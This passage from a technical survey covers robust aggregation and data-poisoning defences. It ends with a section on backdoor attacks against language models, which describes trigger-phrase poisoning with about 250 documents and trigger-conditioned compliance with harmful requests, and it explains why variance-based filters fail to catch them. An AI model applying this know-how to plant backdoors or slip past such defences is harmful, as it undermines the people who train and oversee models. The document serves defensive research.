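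In the running example with 10,000 dimensions, the coordinate-wise median's error of 14 is large compared with the clean points' standard deviation of 1 in any one direction, but small compared with their distance of about 100 from the centre. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) uses another definition, under which its bound includes √d for the coordinate-wise median but not for the geometric median. Both medians had errors above 10 in the running example, so a bound without d does not show that an aggregator is safe in high dimensions.

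The actual gap between the two errors depends on how the clean updates are spread. If T is their total variance and L is the largest variance in any direction, the coordinate-wise error is of order √(εT) and the variance-based error is of order √(εL). The ratio is √(T/L), which equals √d, where d is the number of parameters, only if the variance is the same in every direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that real data often have large variance in a few directions and little in many others. T/L may then be far smaller than d, which reduces the advantage of the variance-based aggregator.

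### When gradients and features are not stable

Stability, the property that no small group of clean points has much effect on the mean or variance, is harder to ensure for gradients and features than for Gaussian samples. Sever also has trouble when a few directions have large variance, because its error bound depends on the largest variance in any direction. The bound is therefore loose in the other directions, where poisoned points can go undetected.

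SPECTRE's choice of k shows a similar problem. With k fixed at 20, it removed 76% of the poison on average but none in the worst case, because the poisoned direction was not among the 20. With k at 100, the average rose to 87%, but in one case SPECTRE removed only 4%. The clean features had heavy tails in some of the extra directions, which made the robust covariance estimate fail. Hayase and colleagues therefore try many values of k and keep the one that makes the scores stand out most. This removed 98% of the poison on average and 87% in the worst case.

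Stability is even harder to check when data is scarce. If 100 clean updates with 262,144 coordinates had independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, the largest sample variance in any direction would be about 2,700 by chance, so a threshold near 1 would be useless. Real gradients are not spread so evenly, but a server with 100 participants still cannot check stability in that many dimensions.

Even perfect stability would not rule out a backdoor. Lee and colleagues caution that an attack might barely bias any single training step and still succeed over many steps. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* adds a second safeguard for this reason. The defense repeatedly trains a separate model from scratch, using only participants that a filter such as SPECTRE classifies as honest, and stops training early, before the model can learn a backdoor from any remaining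 poison. The paper's proof that this works covers only a simplified setting.

### Efficient robust learning in 2026

Efficient algorithms can now match the best possible guarantee on overall accuracy in classification. Suppose an attacker replaces a fraction ε of n labelled examples, and some unknown rule from a known family labels the clean ones perfectly. The obvious method is to choose the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the corrupted data. The true rule makes at most εn mistakes on that data, so the chosen rule does too. But the chosen rule's mistakes may all be on genuine examples, and it may also be wrong on the εn genuine examples that the attacker removed. Its error can therefore reach 2ε.

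In 2026 Blanc showed that a classifier that makes some choices at random can bring the error down to within any small margin of ε, the fraction of examples corrupted. No method can do better, but the algorithm was not efficient. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues gave efficient versions in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026). With a tenth of the examples corrupted, the guaranteed error falls from about 20% to about 10%.

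The method treats every rule in the family as possibly the true one. For each rule, it estimates what share of the data the attacker must have replaced if that rule were true, and allows the classifier to disagree with the rule on at most that share of inputs. For the true rule, this share is at most about ε. To meet all the limits, the algorithm takes a weighted vote among the rules, gives more weight to those whose limits the vote exceeds, and repeats. The final classifier uses the vote from a randomly chosen round.

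Klivans and colleagues assume that the learner also has a clean, unlabelled sample from the same distribution. One version of their algorithm needs a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest mistakes, a task that is NP-hard even for classifiers with a flat boundary. Another version avoids the subroutine for well-behaved distributions such as the Gaussian. Its running time for a flat boundary in d dimensions is about d^(1/γ²), where γ is the extra error allowed. With γ = 0.1, that is about d¹⁰⁰, so the result settles what is possible in polynomial time but is not a practical defence.

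### What 250 documents can do

All these guarantees depend on the fraction of corrupted data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the fraction.

The experiments used models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

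The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The table gives their share of each model's training data and √ε, the order of the error, in standard deviations, that a robust mean allows when only the variance is known. The last column gives the separation, also in standard deviations, that guarantees detection under the lemma of Tran and colleagues.

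| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share (ε) | √ε | Separation that guarantees detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 0.0059 | 410 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 0.0032 | 760 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 0.0017 | 1,400 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 0.0013 | 1,900 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the allowed error falls by a factor of almost five, yet the attack worked equally well. The bound is correct, but it limits only how far the poison can move an average over all the training data, and at these fractions that distance is tiny. It therefore guarantees that the model will handle ordinary text almost as well as it would without the poison. A backdoored model also does this, because the attacker wants the backdoor to go unnoticed.

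The trigger practically never occurs in clean text, so the model's response to it has almost no effect on the average loss that Sever and similar methods protect. For the same reason, training on clean examples does little to undo the behaviour. Small pushes in the same direction can add up over many training steps. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack's success depends on the number of successive steps containing poison, because packing more poisoned examples into each step made the attack less efficient.

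The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned existing models to refuse harmful requests. Poisoned examples taught the models to comply when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples did little to change how many poisoned examples the attacker needed.

Variance-based methods could still help if a defender first narrowed the search to a smaller group of examples. Spectral signatures worked on CIFAR-10 partly because the method was applied to one label at a time, which made the poisoned share ten times as large as in the whole dataset. In a group of 10,000 documents, 250 poisoned ones would make up 2.5%, a share at which SPECTRE succeeded on images. But the text used to train language models has no such labels, so the defender would need another way to find a group that contains the poisoned documents.

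Souly and colleagues tested the attack only with simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors planted during the initial training survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, and earlier studies of this question were inconclusive.
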